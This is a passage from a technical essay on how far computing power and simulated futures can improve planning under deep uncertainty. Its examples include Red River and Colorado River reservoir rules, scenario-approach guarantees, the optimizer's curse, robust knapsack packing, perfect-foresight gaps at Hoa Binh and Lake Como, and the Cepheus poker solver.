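The robust search took 400,000 hours, not much more than the first experiment. It ran 1.6 billion simulations, testing about 32 million rules on 50 series each, compared with 1.5 billion simulations before. With a similar amount of computing, the team tested about one forty-seventh as many rules but got much better protection against floods. Further search on the historical record alone would not have achieved this, because a rule can score perfectly on that record and still fail in other futures. The 65% is therefore due partly to computing power and partly to testing each rule on many series instead of only the historical record.

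### The Colorado River

Planners for the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico, ran thousands of simulations in 2006. A 2012 study of the river's supply and demand, to which RAND contributed its methods for deep uncertainty, used hundreds of thousands. Later, at a workshop held by RAND and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a supercomputer ran about 60,000 in 45 minutes, fast enough for planners to ask for new results during a meeting.

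The most recent analysis supports a real decision about how to share out water from the two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, because the existing rules were due to expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the reservoirs, published a draft environmental impact statement in January 2026 and a final one in July. For the draft, the agency combined 400 possible series of river flows with three starting levels of storage to produce 1,200 futures for each strategy, according to its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026). (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.) The final statement, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), uses 400 futures.

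With only a handful of strategies to test, this is far fewer simulations than in 2012. Each future now had to feed other models too, covering such things as power generation, fish and dust, so the comparison understates the work involved. Still, the agency put much of its effort into choosing a small number of futures well. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) lists five sources:

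| Source of the flow series | Series used |
|---|---|
| Recorded flows from 1988 to 2023, resampled | 36 |
| Projections from climate models | 64 |
| Recorded flows, adjusted for a drying trend and larger swings | 100 |
| Flows from a severe drought between 1576 and 1600, in random order | 50 of 100 |
| Flows from older climate models, arranged in wet and dry spells taken from reconstructions of past centuries | 150 of 5,600 |

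The agency included every series from the first three sources. To choose from the other two, it described each series by 13 statistics, such as the flow in its driest ten years, and used an algorithm that repeatedly picks the series least like those already chosen. This fills gaps in the range of conditions with as few simulations as possible. Before choosing from the last source, the agency removed 996 very wet series because it doubted their high flows and did not want them to make the collection wetter.

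The 400 futures are therefore not a random sample of what may happen, so a strategy that works in 80% of them doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of working. Reclamation uses the percentages to rank strategies, and runs a machine-learning algorithm to find the river flow below which each one is likely to fail. The table gives results from the final statement, with water in millions of acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). Below 3,500 feet, Lake Powell is close to the level at which its dam can no longer generate electricity, and 975 feet is a similar warning level for Lake Mead. The representative preferred strategy is a simulated version of the plan the government favoured.

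| Strategy | Largest planned cut per year | Futures in which Powell always stays above 3,500 feet | Futures in which Mead always stays above 975 feet | Ten-year average flow at which Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 or less |
| Basic coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 or less |
| Supply driven (two versions) | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81% | 12.5 or less |
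| Representative preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 or less |
| Enhanced coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 or less |
| Maximum operational flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 or less |

The choice of strategy greatly affects Lake Powell, only partly because of the size of the cuts. Enhanced coordination has a smaller maximum cut than the preferred strategy but protects Powell better, partly because it sends less water downstream from Powell. The two versions of the supply-driven strategy differ only in how they divide the cuts among users, yet one protects Mead in 81% of futures and the other in 69%. A wide search could improve details such as how much water Powell releases and how the cuts are divided.

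The agency widened its search, mostly by involving more people. In 2023 it opened a website where anyone could design a strategy and have it tested in thousands of futures by cloud computing. By November 2025, the site had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. The site played a major role in shaping the maximum-flexibility strategy, which was the most robust for Lake Powell. But 356 strategies is far fewer than the 32 million rules in the Red River search, so an automated search might well find a better one. That strategy would also have to be lawful and acceptable to people who disagree about who should go without water.

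In the driest futures, the obstacle is a lack of water, and Reclamation warns that even unprecedented cuts may fail to stabilize the reservoirs. In these futures, the river averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year over the next ten years. That is 1.8 to 5.0 million less than in 2012–2021, the driest ten-year period on record, while the largest cut in any of the strategies is 4.0 million. In August 2026, Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, enough to cover a shortfall of 2.5 million a year for only five years, even if operators could drain them completely. Even the three most protective strategies leave Mead below 975 feet in 49% to 59% of months in these futures.

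A better operating rule can reduce the damage but can't make more water arrive. Such failures also don't measure a strategy's regret, which is how much worse it does than a plan made with perfect foresight. A planner who knew that a terrible drought was coming would start saving water earlier, but the reservoirs might still fall below the warning levels. A strategy could then fail Reclamation's test and still have very little regret.

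Forecasting has not solved the problem either. Reclamation began investing heavily in better predictions of the river's flow in 2004 and reports only limited improvement. The flow record also keeps changing. The agency's estimates for 2026 suggest that 2017–2026 will replace 2012–2021 as the driest ten years on record, with an average flow of about 11.5 million acre-feet.

The government has now made its decision, though the plan faces a court challenge. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) sets limits for 2027 to 2036, within which the department expects to issue detailed rules for two years at a time. This lets it respond to the river's actual condition and leaves room for an agreement among the seven states, which failed to reach one in years of negotiation. The first rules cut deliveries to Arizona, California and Nevada by 1.25 million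 acre-feet in each of the next two years (Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). Nevada sued within days of the announcement (Rodas, *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds Over Colorado River*, 2026). The old agreements expired on 1 October (Winslow, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired. What happens next?*, 2026), and later that month Arizona asked to join Nevada's case (Casanova, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*, 2026). In early November the federal government was asking for more time to respond to Arizona's challenge (Klepp, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026).

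### The missing comparison with perfect foresight

The Texas and Red River studies support the argument from search for problems with too many possible strategies for people to examine, which is where the argument is most plausible. On the Colorado, the supply of water, the quality of forecasts and the lack of agreement now seem to matter more than the number of simulations.

None of the three cases measures how far the best robust strategy still is from perfect foresight. Hypervolume compares a set of rules with the best set that some search has found. The 65% reduction in flood damage is relative to rules that had done very badly, so the robust rules could still be far from perfect foresight or almost match it.

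The Red River team had enough computing time to estimate part of the gap. At the speed of the first experiment, one run of 16 cooperating searches on a single inflow series takes about 3,700 hours, so tuning separate rules to each of the 50 series would take roughly 190,000 hours, less than half the time the robust search used. For each objective, the team could then have compared the robust rules' result in each series with the best result of the rules tuned to that series.

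Even this would probably underestimate the gap, because a rule tuned to a particular series still responds only to the date, the water in storage and the previous day's inflow. A planner with perfect foresight could empty the reservoirs just before a great flood and keep them full in other years. A full comparison is easier for a single reservoir, and analysts have done this for Hoa Binh, one of the four on the Red River.

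## How many simulated futures are enough?

The Red River team tuned its robust rules to 50 inflow series, and the Bureau of Reclamation compared strategies for the Colorado on 400 futures. A planner with far more computing power could use billions. The first futures added provide most of the benefit, but how many are needed depends on what the planner wants to learn and where the futures come from.

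### Estimating an average

If a planner draws N futures at random and averages a strategy's cost over them, the typical error in that average, called the standard error, is σ/√N. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the cost varies from one future to another. Cutting the standard error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many futures.

In the levee case with a true chance of 0.1, the low levee costs 60 in most futures and 260 in the rest, so σ is 200 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 60. With 100 futures the standard error is 6, and with a million it is 0.06. Since the low levee costs 80 on average and the high one costs 100, 100 futures are almost always enough to identify the cheaper levee. Running the other 999,900 makes the estimate more precise but hardly ever changes the decision.

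If the true chance were 0.19, just below the break-even point, the averages would be 98 and 100, and the planner would need about 6,000 futures to bring the standard error down to 1. But the wrong levee would be only 2 worse on average. When two strategies are hard to tell apart because their averages are close, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

Estimating the effect of rare disasters is a better use for a large computer. Suppose one future in 10,000 brings a loss of 10 million. This adds 1,000 to the average cost, but a random sample of 400 futures has a 96% chance of missing it. To estimate its contribution to within about 10%, the planner needs roughly 100 occurrences, which takes about a million futures.

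### A guarantee from a few thousand futures

Often the planner wants a plan that rarely fails, and an accurate average is beside the point. The control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed a method for this called the scenario approach, and Campi and Simone Garatti later sharpened the theory. The planner draws N futures at random and finds the cheapest plan that works in all of them. If N is large enough, that plan will almost certainly work in nearly all the other futures too. A sufficient number is

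N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d),

a formula that *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) gives in an equivalent form. The symbol ε is the probability of failure that the planner will tolerate. β is the chance of drawing such an unrepresentative set of futures that the plan fails more often than that. The number of quantities the plan has to set is d, and ln is the natural logarithm.

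| Quantities to set (d) | Tolerated failure (ε) | Doubt (β) | Sufficient number of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | one in a million | about 4,800 |
| 10 | 0.1% | one in a million | about 47,600 |
| 10 | 1% | one in a trillion | about 7,500 |
| 176 | 1% | one in a million | about 38,000 |

Lowering the failure rate takes many more simulated futures than raising confidence to near-certainty. The formula slightly overestimates the number needed. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties of multi-stage and recursive scenario programs* (2014) gives the exact condition, which reduces the first figure in the table to about 3,300.

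Suppose a city's plan is a single number, the height of a levee. The city draws N possible sea levels and builds the levee just high enough for the highest of them. Let h be the height that the sea exceeds in 1% of futures. The levee is lower than h only if all N draws are below h, which has a probability of 0.99ᴺ. With 1,375 draws, that is one in a million. When the plan consists of d numbers, up to d of the drawn futures can determine it, and the others act as independent tests that it has passed.

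The formula has no term for the number of uncertain factors, so a plan with 500 of them requires no more simulated futures than a plan with five. This helps planners who have only ordinary computers.

However, the theorem holds only under the conditions listed in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013). The problem must be convex, which roughly means that a compromise between two workable plans also works. This is true of a levee's height but generally not of yes-or-no choices or complicated operating rules. The last row of the table, which uses the number of parameters in the Red River rule, therefore gives only a sense of scale.

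A plan that rarely fails can also be far from the best one. The levee built for the highest of 1,375 sea levels will typically fail in only about 0.07% of futures. The city was willing to accept 1%, so the levee is taller than necessary. Extra computing can correct this. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) describes how a planner can draw more futures and then discard some of them, so that under mild conditions the result approaches the true optimum. The city could draw 100,000 sea levels, ignore the 850 highest and build for the next one. The guarantee would be the same as before, but the levee would be lower and would fail in about 0.85% of futures.

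The most demanding condition is that the futures come from the true probability distribution. Under deep uncertainty nobody knows that distribution, so the guarantee covers only futures like those the simulator draws. Suppose an ice sheet has a real 10% chance of collapsing, but the simulator produces a collapse once in 100,000 futures. A draw of 4,800 futures will probably contain no collapse, in which case a levee that fails whenever the ice sheet collapses will pass the test.

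More draws can make up for a limited error of this kind. If no group of futures is more than ten times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then a plan that fails in 0.1% of simulated futures has at most a 1% chance of failing in reality. The planner can therefore guard against a tenfold error in the probabilities by using 47,600 simulated futures instead of 4,800. But no number of draws is enough if the simulator never produces a collapse.

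### Covering everything, or looking for trouble

A planner who distrusts all probabilities might try to test every combination of assumptions. With k uncertain factors and ten levels for each, that takes 10ᵏ runs. Ten factors need 10 billion runs, which is feasible for a fast simulator. Thirty factors need 10³⁰ runs, which would take about 32,000 years on a computer that tests a billion billion futures per second. Random sampling avoids this exponential growth because it supports a weaker claim, that the plan works in most futures, weighted by probability.

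Searching for the futures that break a plan, as Lempert and colleagues recommend, is usually more efficient. The computer starts with one future, alters it slightly, keeps the change if the plan does worse, and repeats. A single failure shows that the plan has a weakness in the simulator, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the plan is sound, because the search may have missed a small region where it fails.

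*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a benchmark that works this way, comparing a computerized economic planner with two simulated markets in invented economies of 150 sectors. In the main set of economies, the planner's average loss is 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better market. An automated adversarial search then adjusts ten kinds of stress, including corruption, cyberattacks and logistics failures, to look for an economy in which the planner loses its lead. Five such searches find none. Fernández Salguero concludes only that these searches did not refute the planner's superiority, because 18 steps through ten dimensions can easily miss a narrow region of failure.

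A bigger computer could take billions of steps without removing the benchmark's other weaknesses. In a typical simulated economy, about 41% of sectors have no firm assigned, which puts the markets at a disadvantage before any stress begins. The adversary can change the stresses but not how the simulator assigns firms, so further searching would leave this bias in place.

### The optimizer's curse

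Simulation can also mislead a planner who compares many strategies. Each strategy's estimated value contains some error, and the top-ranked strategy is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name for this effect to a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler.

The effect arises even if every estimate is right on average. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best strategy's, but its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best strategy's, which averages zero.

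Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for up to ten strategies. The figures apply when the strategies are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* provides methods for extending them to more strategies.

| Equally good strategies | How much too good the apparent best looks, in standard errors |
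|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |
| 1 million | about 4.9 |
| 10 billion | about 6.4 |

If the strategies are equally good, the planner will be disappointed but will have lost nothing by the choice. The curse does damage when some strategies are worse than others. Suppose an established strategy is worth 1 and the planner knows this exactly. A thousand new strategies are each worth 0, but their estimates have a standard error of 1. The most promising new strategy will appear to be worth about 3.2, so the planner will almost certainly pick it and lose 1. With a hundred times as many futures, the standard error falls to 0.1, the most promising new strategy appears to be worth about 0.32, and the planner keeps the established one.

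As the strategies' true values move apart, the disappointment also shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error that had made it look too small. For three strategies whose true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 they first reported, and the planner picks the best of the three 73% of the time.

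The testing each strategy needs grows slowly as the search widens. With n strategies and N futures, the top strategy's score is too high by at most about σ√(2 ln n / N). Going from a thousand strategies to a million multiplies the exaggeration by 1.5, and testing each strategy on 2.25 times as many futures cancels the increase. Testing all the strategies on the same futures also helps. An unusually mild set then raises all their scores, and Smith and Winkler expected this kind of shared error to reduce the disappointment.

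As a remedy that needs no extra simulation, they also proposed pulling each estimate towards what the planner expected beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that this requires probabilities for the strategies' true values, and asks where the planner would get them.

More computing thus removes the curse if the simulator is right. Smith and Winkler define a strategy's true value as the one an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power, but that value still depends on the analyst's own model and beliefs. Suppose the simulator misjudges each strategy, with independent errors that are typically 10. The apparent best of a thousand strategies would then look about 32 too good, and the best of a million about 49. This exaggeration grows as the planner compares more strategies, and simulating more futures does not reduce it.

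### A short record at Folsom Reservoir

When planners tune a rule to a short historical record, the rule can also fit the particular floods and droughts in that record, including their order. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting.

Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider studied the problem at Folsom Reservoir in California in *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross‐Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting in Reservoir Control Policy Search* (2020). Their operating rules are decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions about current conditions to decide how much water to release. They published their code and data as *Data Repository for 'Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting'* (2020).

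The team produced 30 trees by running 30 searches on the record from 1982 to 2016. It ran another 30 searches on resampled versions of those years, guided by a reconstruction of annual flows back to the year 900. It then tested the trees on series resampled from a different period, 1923 to 1981. Selecting trees by their results on flows that the search had not used helped, as did combining the decisions of several trees. Some combinations of these methods improved both water supply and flood protection on the test series with the same amount of computing.

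Extra search alone could not have had this effect, because the number of years on record limits accuracy. Simulating the same 35 years a billion times reproduces the same floods each time, and a flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 70% chance of being absent from any 35-year period.

### Thirteen futures against fifty

Climate models can supply futures that the historical record lacks, but planners still have to choose which ones to use. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness of reservoir operating policies...*, tested how this choice affects operating policies for Shasta, Oroville and Folsom, three large reservoirs in northern California. The study used 97 climate scenarios and focused on 2070 to 2100. Across these scenarios, average river flow by the end of the century ranges from about half to one and a half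 times the historical level.

Cohen and colleagues searched for better values of 34 settings in the existing operating rules, such as how cautiously to forecast water from snowmelt. The search had five objectives, including flood control, water exports and hydropower. For each scenario, they calculated how well the existing rules would perform and how well the best settings for that scenario alone would perform, which they call perfect foresight. They used hypervolume to score each set of rules on a scale where 0 means no improvement on the existing rules and 1 means equal to perfect foresight.

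They then sorted the scenarios into three groups. In the high-regret group, the existing rules fall far short of perfect foresight. The other two groups have low regret, one mostly wet and the other mostly dry. They randomly split the scenarios in each group into a training set, which the search used to tune the rules, and a test set.

| Futures used for testing | Best futures for training | Other results |
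|---|---|---|
| 12 high-regret | The 13 high-regret ones, or all 50 | No significant difference between these two |
| 16 low-regret wet | 30: high-regret and wet | Adding dry futures made results worse. The 13 high-regret futures beat 37 low-regret ones, wet and dry. |
| 19 low-regret dry | 33: high-regret and dry | The sets with low-regret wet futures but no low-regret dry ones ranked lowest. The 13 again beat the 37. |
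| All 47 | No clear winner | The 13 high-regret futures and the full 50 each beat every set that had only low-regret futures. |

A few well-chosen futures were therefore as useful as a much larger collection, and they took less computing time. Finding the perfect-foresight settings for all 97 scenarios and then training on the 13 took 9,733 computing hours, compared with 24,500 for training on the full set. Most of the rules that did well held back water early in the season to make up for the shrinking snowpack.

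On the wet futures, training on all 50 futures gave worse results than training on 30 of them. One likely reason is that a single rule with 34 settings has to compromise between wet and dry conditions. The larger search may also have stopped too early, since every training search ended after 50,000 trials and Cohen and colleagues found that searches converge more slowly as the number of futures grows. Using more computing power to run the larger search longer might remove part of the disadvantage.

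The study comes closer than the Red River work to measuring the gap from perfect foresight, but it leaves the size of the gap unclear. Cohen and colleagues plot the scores as curves and compare them with significance tests, but do not report an average for any training set. The high-regret test has only 12 futures, so a significance test could miss a noticeable difference between two sets of rules. The scores also count only rules that beat the existing ones in every test future, a filter that a real planner could not apply in advance. Finally, their version of perfect foresight still uses the existing form of rule, so even a score of 1 would not mean the whole gap had closed.

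### Which futures to include

Other researchers have looked for small sets of futures to use during the search. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) compared searches that use one reference future, a few selected futures or a large ensemble. According to Cohen and colleagues, Eker and Kwakkel (2018) selected futures that were as varied and as relevant to policy as possible, while Giudici and colleagues (2020) wrote an algorithm that looks for the smallest set that still produces robust solutions.

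Small sets can also be enough for comparing finished strategies. Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023) ranked policies for Lake Mead on 500 futures, a set also used in Bonham's *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2023), and then on smaller and smaller sets to see whether the order changed. They could rank the policies accurately with fewer futures than earlier studies had used, though the number needed depended on the objective and the measure of robustness.

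McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, found a similar pattern in a standard test problem about a town that pollutes its lake. Different sets of futures gave very different robustness values for each strategy but ranked the strategies in nearly the same order. They also surveyed studies that aim to cover a broad range of conditions and found that these typically use between 100 and 15,000 futures. If only the ranking matters, many of those simulations may be unnecessary.

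The range of futures can matter more than their number. McPhail and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on airport planning in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when future demand varied within a narrow range, but lost to it when the range was wide. Adding a million futures from the narrow range would only have made the planner more confident in the fixed plan. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities* reports that, on the Colorado River, the choice of range changed which water users appeared most robust and which conditions seemed to threaten them. This finding is compatible with that of McPhail and colleagues, who ranked strategies for a much simpler system, but it suggests that their result may not carry over to every real river.

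Planners have responded by going beyond the historical record. In at least half of the 400 futures that the Bureau of Reclamation chose, the worst droughts lasting from 2 to 20 years are drier than any of the same length between 1906 and 2024. For flood control, Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues tested three types of operating policy on floods scaled up to sizes expected once in 100, 200 and 300 years (*Comparing the robustness of forecast-informed reservoir operating policies under forecast uncertainty and hydrologic extremes*, 2026). A few futures like these can expose a weakness that no number of reruns of a mild record would reveal.

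## What gap remains when the search is nearly perfect?

Most of the searches described so far weren't guaranteed to find the best strategy, so search error could explain part of any gap they left. In a few well-defined problems, a computer can find the best strategy exactly, or come so close that further searching would hardly matter. Any gap that remains in these problems comes mainly from what the planner doesn't know.

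### Packing a knapsack without knowing the weights

In *The Price of Robustness*, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim (2004) looked for a way to protect a plan against errors in its estimates without giving up too much performance. An older method, by A. L. Soyster, required a plan to work even if every uncertain quantity took its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim considered this too cautious because so many quantities seldom go wrong together. They let the planner choose an uncertainty budget, Γ, the number of quantities that may take their worst values at once. A budget of zero means trusting the estimates completely, and a budget that covers every quantity gives Soyster's method.

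One of their examples is a knapsack that can hold a weight of 4,000. The planner wants the most valuable load that fits, choosing from 200 items that each have a value between 16 and 77 and an estimated weight between 20 and 29. Each item's true weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10%, and the planner has to pack before weighing anything.

With a budget of 36, the load must fit even if the 36 packed items with the largest possible overruns all turn out as heavy as they can be. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 36 items out of 200, but the theory of linear programming makes it unnecessary to go through them. If item j can overrun by δⱼ, the worst total overrun equals the smallest value, over all z ≥ 0, of

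Γz + Σⱼ max(δⱼ − z, 0),

where the sum runs over the packed items. For a fixed z, the planner faces an ordinary knapsack problem with slightly heavier items and a slightly smaller knapsack. The smallest value always occurs when z is zero or equals one of the overruns, and here there are only ten different overruns, from 2.0 to 2.9. Solving eleven ordinary knapsack problems therefore gives the exact answer, and a laptop can do that in seconds.

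| Uncertainty budget | Value of the load | Loss of value | Chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | none | about 50% |
| 14.1 | 5,557 | 0.63% | at most 18% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54% | at most 0.57% |
| 59.4 | 5,456 | 2.43% | at most 0.002% |
| 200 (every item) | 5,283 | 5.5% | none |

(With a fractional budget, one more item may overrun by part of its limit.)

Complete protection takes up about 9% of the knapsack's capacity but reduces the value by only 5.5%, because the planner leaves out the items that are worth least for their weight. The planner can get most of this protection while losing much less value, since independent errors tend to cancel. To keep the chance of overloading below 1%, a planner with n uncertain items must protect against errors in roughly 1 + 2.33√n of them, which is 24 items out of 100 but only 105 out of 2,000. With just five items, the planner has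 to protect against errors in all of them.

Search error is zero in every row, so the loss depends entirely on how much the planner insures against. The loss is measured against a plan that trusts the estimates and overloads the knapsack about half the time, not against perfect foresight. A planner who knew the real weights could probably pack slightly more than 5,592 on average by choosing items that turned out to be light.

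The small loss also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose all the estimates came from one faulty scale, so every item is off by the same percentage, anywhere from −10% to +10%. The load packed with a budget of 36.8 has only about 2.6% to spare, so it would be too heavy more than a third of the time. To be safe, the planner would have to give up nearly the full 5.5%. A computer can solve either version exactly, but it can't determine from the 200 estimates whether the scale was faulty. In open-ended planning, someone would also have to list the uncertain quantities and set limits on their errors, both of which this example takes as given.

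### Four days' warning at Hoa Binh

The knapsack problem involves a single decision, but an operator at Hoa Binh, one of the four large dams in the Red River study, makes a new one every day. Because this case has only one reservoir, Giuliani, Pianosi and Castelletti (*Making the most of data*) could use dynamic programming to calculate almost exactly what an operator with perfect foresight would have done between 1995 and 2006. This benchmark allows any sequence of releases, whereas the perfect-foresight settings in the California study had to keep the existing form of rule.

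The team then searched for rules that a real operator could follow. The simplest depends only on the date. The others also use the amount of water in the reservoir and the previous day's flow at one or two river gauges. A selection algorithm chose the gauges from 12 measurements of rain and river flow by checking which best explained the releases made with perfect foresight.

The flood score is the squared number of centimetres by which the water in Hanoi exceeds 9.5 metres, averaged over all days, so a day 20 centimetres over that limit counts four times as much as a day 10 centimetres over. Each row of the table gives the rule that came closest to one chosen compromise between flood protection and electricity.

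| What the operator knows | Flood score (lower is better) | Electricity (million kWh a day) | Share of the flood gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 399.8 | 23.2 | 0% |
| Date and water in the reservoir | 314.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| The same, plus flow in the Lo River | 259.6 | 24.0 | 47% |
| The same, plus flow in the Da River above the dam | 238.0 | 23.9 | 55% |
| The whole future | 104.3 | 24.9 | 100% |

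The Lo helped more than the Da, although the dam stands on the Da. The Lo joins the river system below the dam, so the operator can't hold its water back and has to leave room for it in the channel.

Perfect foresight is most useful for balancing electricity generation and flood control. An operator with only one of these goals would not need much of a forecast, and could keep the release at the turbines' capacity to generate electricity or keep the reservoir low to guard against floods. To do well at both, the operator has to keep the reservoir full until just before a flood. The rule based on the date alone empties it more than a month too early every year, including years without a large flood.

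The best rule leaves about 45% of the gap. Giuliani and his co-authors argue that closing it would require at least four days' warning of a flood, because lowering the reservoir enough to catch a large flood takes that long. Rain and river measurements from upstream in China might provide that warning, but the team did not have access to them.

Incomplete searching could still account for some of the remainder. Only the perfect-foresight benchmark is nearly exact, because the team found the other rules by evolutionary search, as in the larger Red River study. The search also gets harder as the rule uses more inputs. The rule has 6 adjustable parameters with only the date and 45 with all four inputs, yet the team gave every version the same 20 searches of 250,000 trials. On the other hand, the team tuned and tested the rules on the same years. The work on Folsom Reservoir suggests that the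 rules would probably do worse in new years, which would make the true gap larger.

*Informing the operations of water reservoirs over multiple temporal scales* (Denaro, Anghileri and colleagues, 2017) separates the effect of information from the effect of search more clearly. It studies Lake Como in Italy, starting from a rule that uses the date and the lake's level. Adding measurements of mountain snow and of the water stored in upstream reservoirs improved the results by about 10%. Using the true total inflow over the next 51 days instead improved three measures of performance by 40% to 58%, and adding the true inflow over the next 7 days brought a further 10% to 15%. Both final rules had four inputs, and the team ran 40 searches of 2 million trials for each version, so the much larger gain must come mostly from knowing more about the future.

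Even those rules performed worse than full perfect foresight, which almost eliminated the conflict between preventing floods and saving water for farms. So part of what looks like an unavoidable trade-off comes from not knowing the future.

Information from far away can improve a reservoir's operating rule. In *Data-driven control of water reservoirs using an emulator of the climate system*, Giuliani, Zaniolo and colleagues (2020) added data on unusual sea-surface temperatures around the world to the inputs of a rule for Lake Como. They report a 59% improvement over a rule based on the lake's storage alone, and a larger one in extreme droughts. The 59% isn't directly comparable with the 10% from snow data because the starting rules differ. Analysts often leave such information out because, in dynamic programming, each extra variable multiplies the computation just as an extra reservoir does.

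Computing power and information therefore complement each other. A faster computer could search thousands of measurements for useful signals and tune a rule that uses many of them, but people must first take those measurements. At Hoa Binh, the team estimated the value of measurements from the electricity an operator would give up to reduce flooding, at an assumed price of 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The reservoir and river data were worth about $2,070 a day, and perfect foresight would be worth another $1,710 a day, or roughly $625,000 a year. These figures apply to one compromise between floods and electricity and don't measure the damage a flood would do to Hanoi.

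In both studies, the team tested the real rules and perfect foresight with the same simulator and recorded weather, so the gaps don't include model error. A planner designing a reservoir for 2070 would also face model error.

### A nearly unbeatable poker player

In poker, the uncertainty comes from an opponent as well as from chance. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. The game has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, which are situations that the player about to act can tell apart.

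A robust strategy for this game is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. When one player's winnings are the other's losses, an equilibrium strategy also has the best possible worst case, so it is a maximin strategy. Researchers measure how far a strategy s falls short of this by its exploitability,

v − min over t of u(s, t),

where u(s, t) is the average result of playing s against an opponent's strategy t, and v is the best average result that a player can guarantee. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can push the player below v.

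*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 article, describes Cepheus, a program that brought this number almost to zero. Cepheus made 1,579 passes through the whole game, playing against itself. For every action at every decision point, it kept a running total of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play. On the next pass, it chose actions in proportion to these totals. It reset negative totals to zero, so an action that began to look good came back into use at once. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, or 900 years on a single core.

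The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes, and all the poker results below use the same unit.) Someone who flawlessly played the most damaging strategy possible against it for 12 hours a day would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of not being ahead after 70 years. For practical purposes, there is no search error left, and the rules are fully known.

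A player who could see the opponent's cards would still do better. Kuhn poker, which Bowling and colleagues use as an illustration, is small enough that the difference can be calculated by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player may bet another chip or pass. The opponent can call or fold after a bet, and can bet or pass after a pass.

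When both players use equilibrium strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, and no amount of computation can reduce that loss. In equilibrium, the opponent always calls a bet with the king, calls a third of the time with the queen, and never calls with the jack. After a pass, the opponent always bets with the king, bluffs a third of the time with the jack, and never bets with the queen.

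Now suppose the first player secretly sees the opponent's card. There are six equally likely deals:

- In the three deals where the first player has the higher card, choosing correctly between betting and passing wins 4/3 of a chip on average.
- In the two deals where the opponent has the king, the first player passes, then folds, and loses 1.
- With the jack against the queen, the first player bluffs and breaks even.

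The average gain is (3 × 4/3 − 2 × 1 + 0)/6 = 1/3 of a chip per hand. The gap between equilibrium play and seeing the card is therefore 7/18 of a chip. The whole gap comes from missing information, because the equilibrium strategy is the best reply to this opponent for a player who can't see the card.

### Opponents with habits

In the terms of the levee example, knowing an opponent's habits means knowing the true probabilities of what the opponent will do with each hand, but not which cards the opponent holds. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play against older poker programs and compared its winnings with those of a strategy designed to win as much as possible from each program without seeing its cards.

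| Program | Most that anyone could win from it | What Cepheus won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 | 9% |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 | 9% |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 | 4% |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 | 8% |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 | 25% |

Against Hyperborean 2009, Cepheus had a regret of about 422. Running the computation forever could improve its guaranteed result by at most 0.986. The rest of the regret comes from playing a strategy that is safe against every opponent. Such a strategy gains when opponents make mistakes, but it never departs from safe play to fully exploit a particular opponent's weakness.

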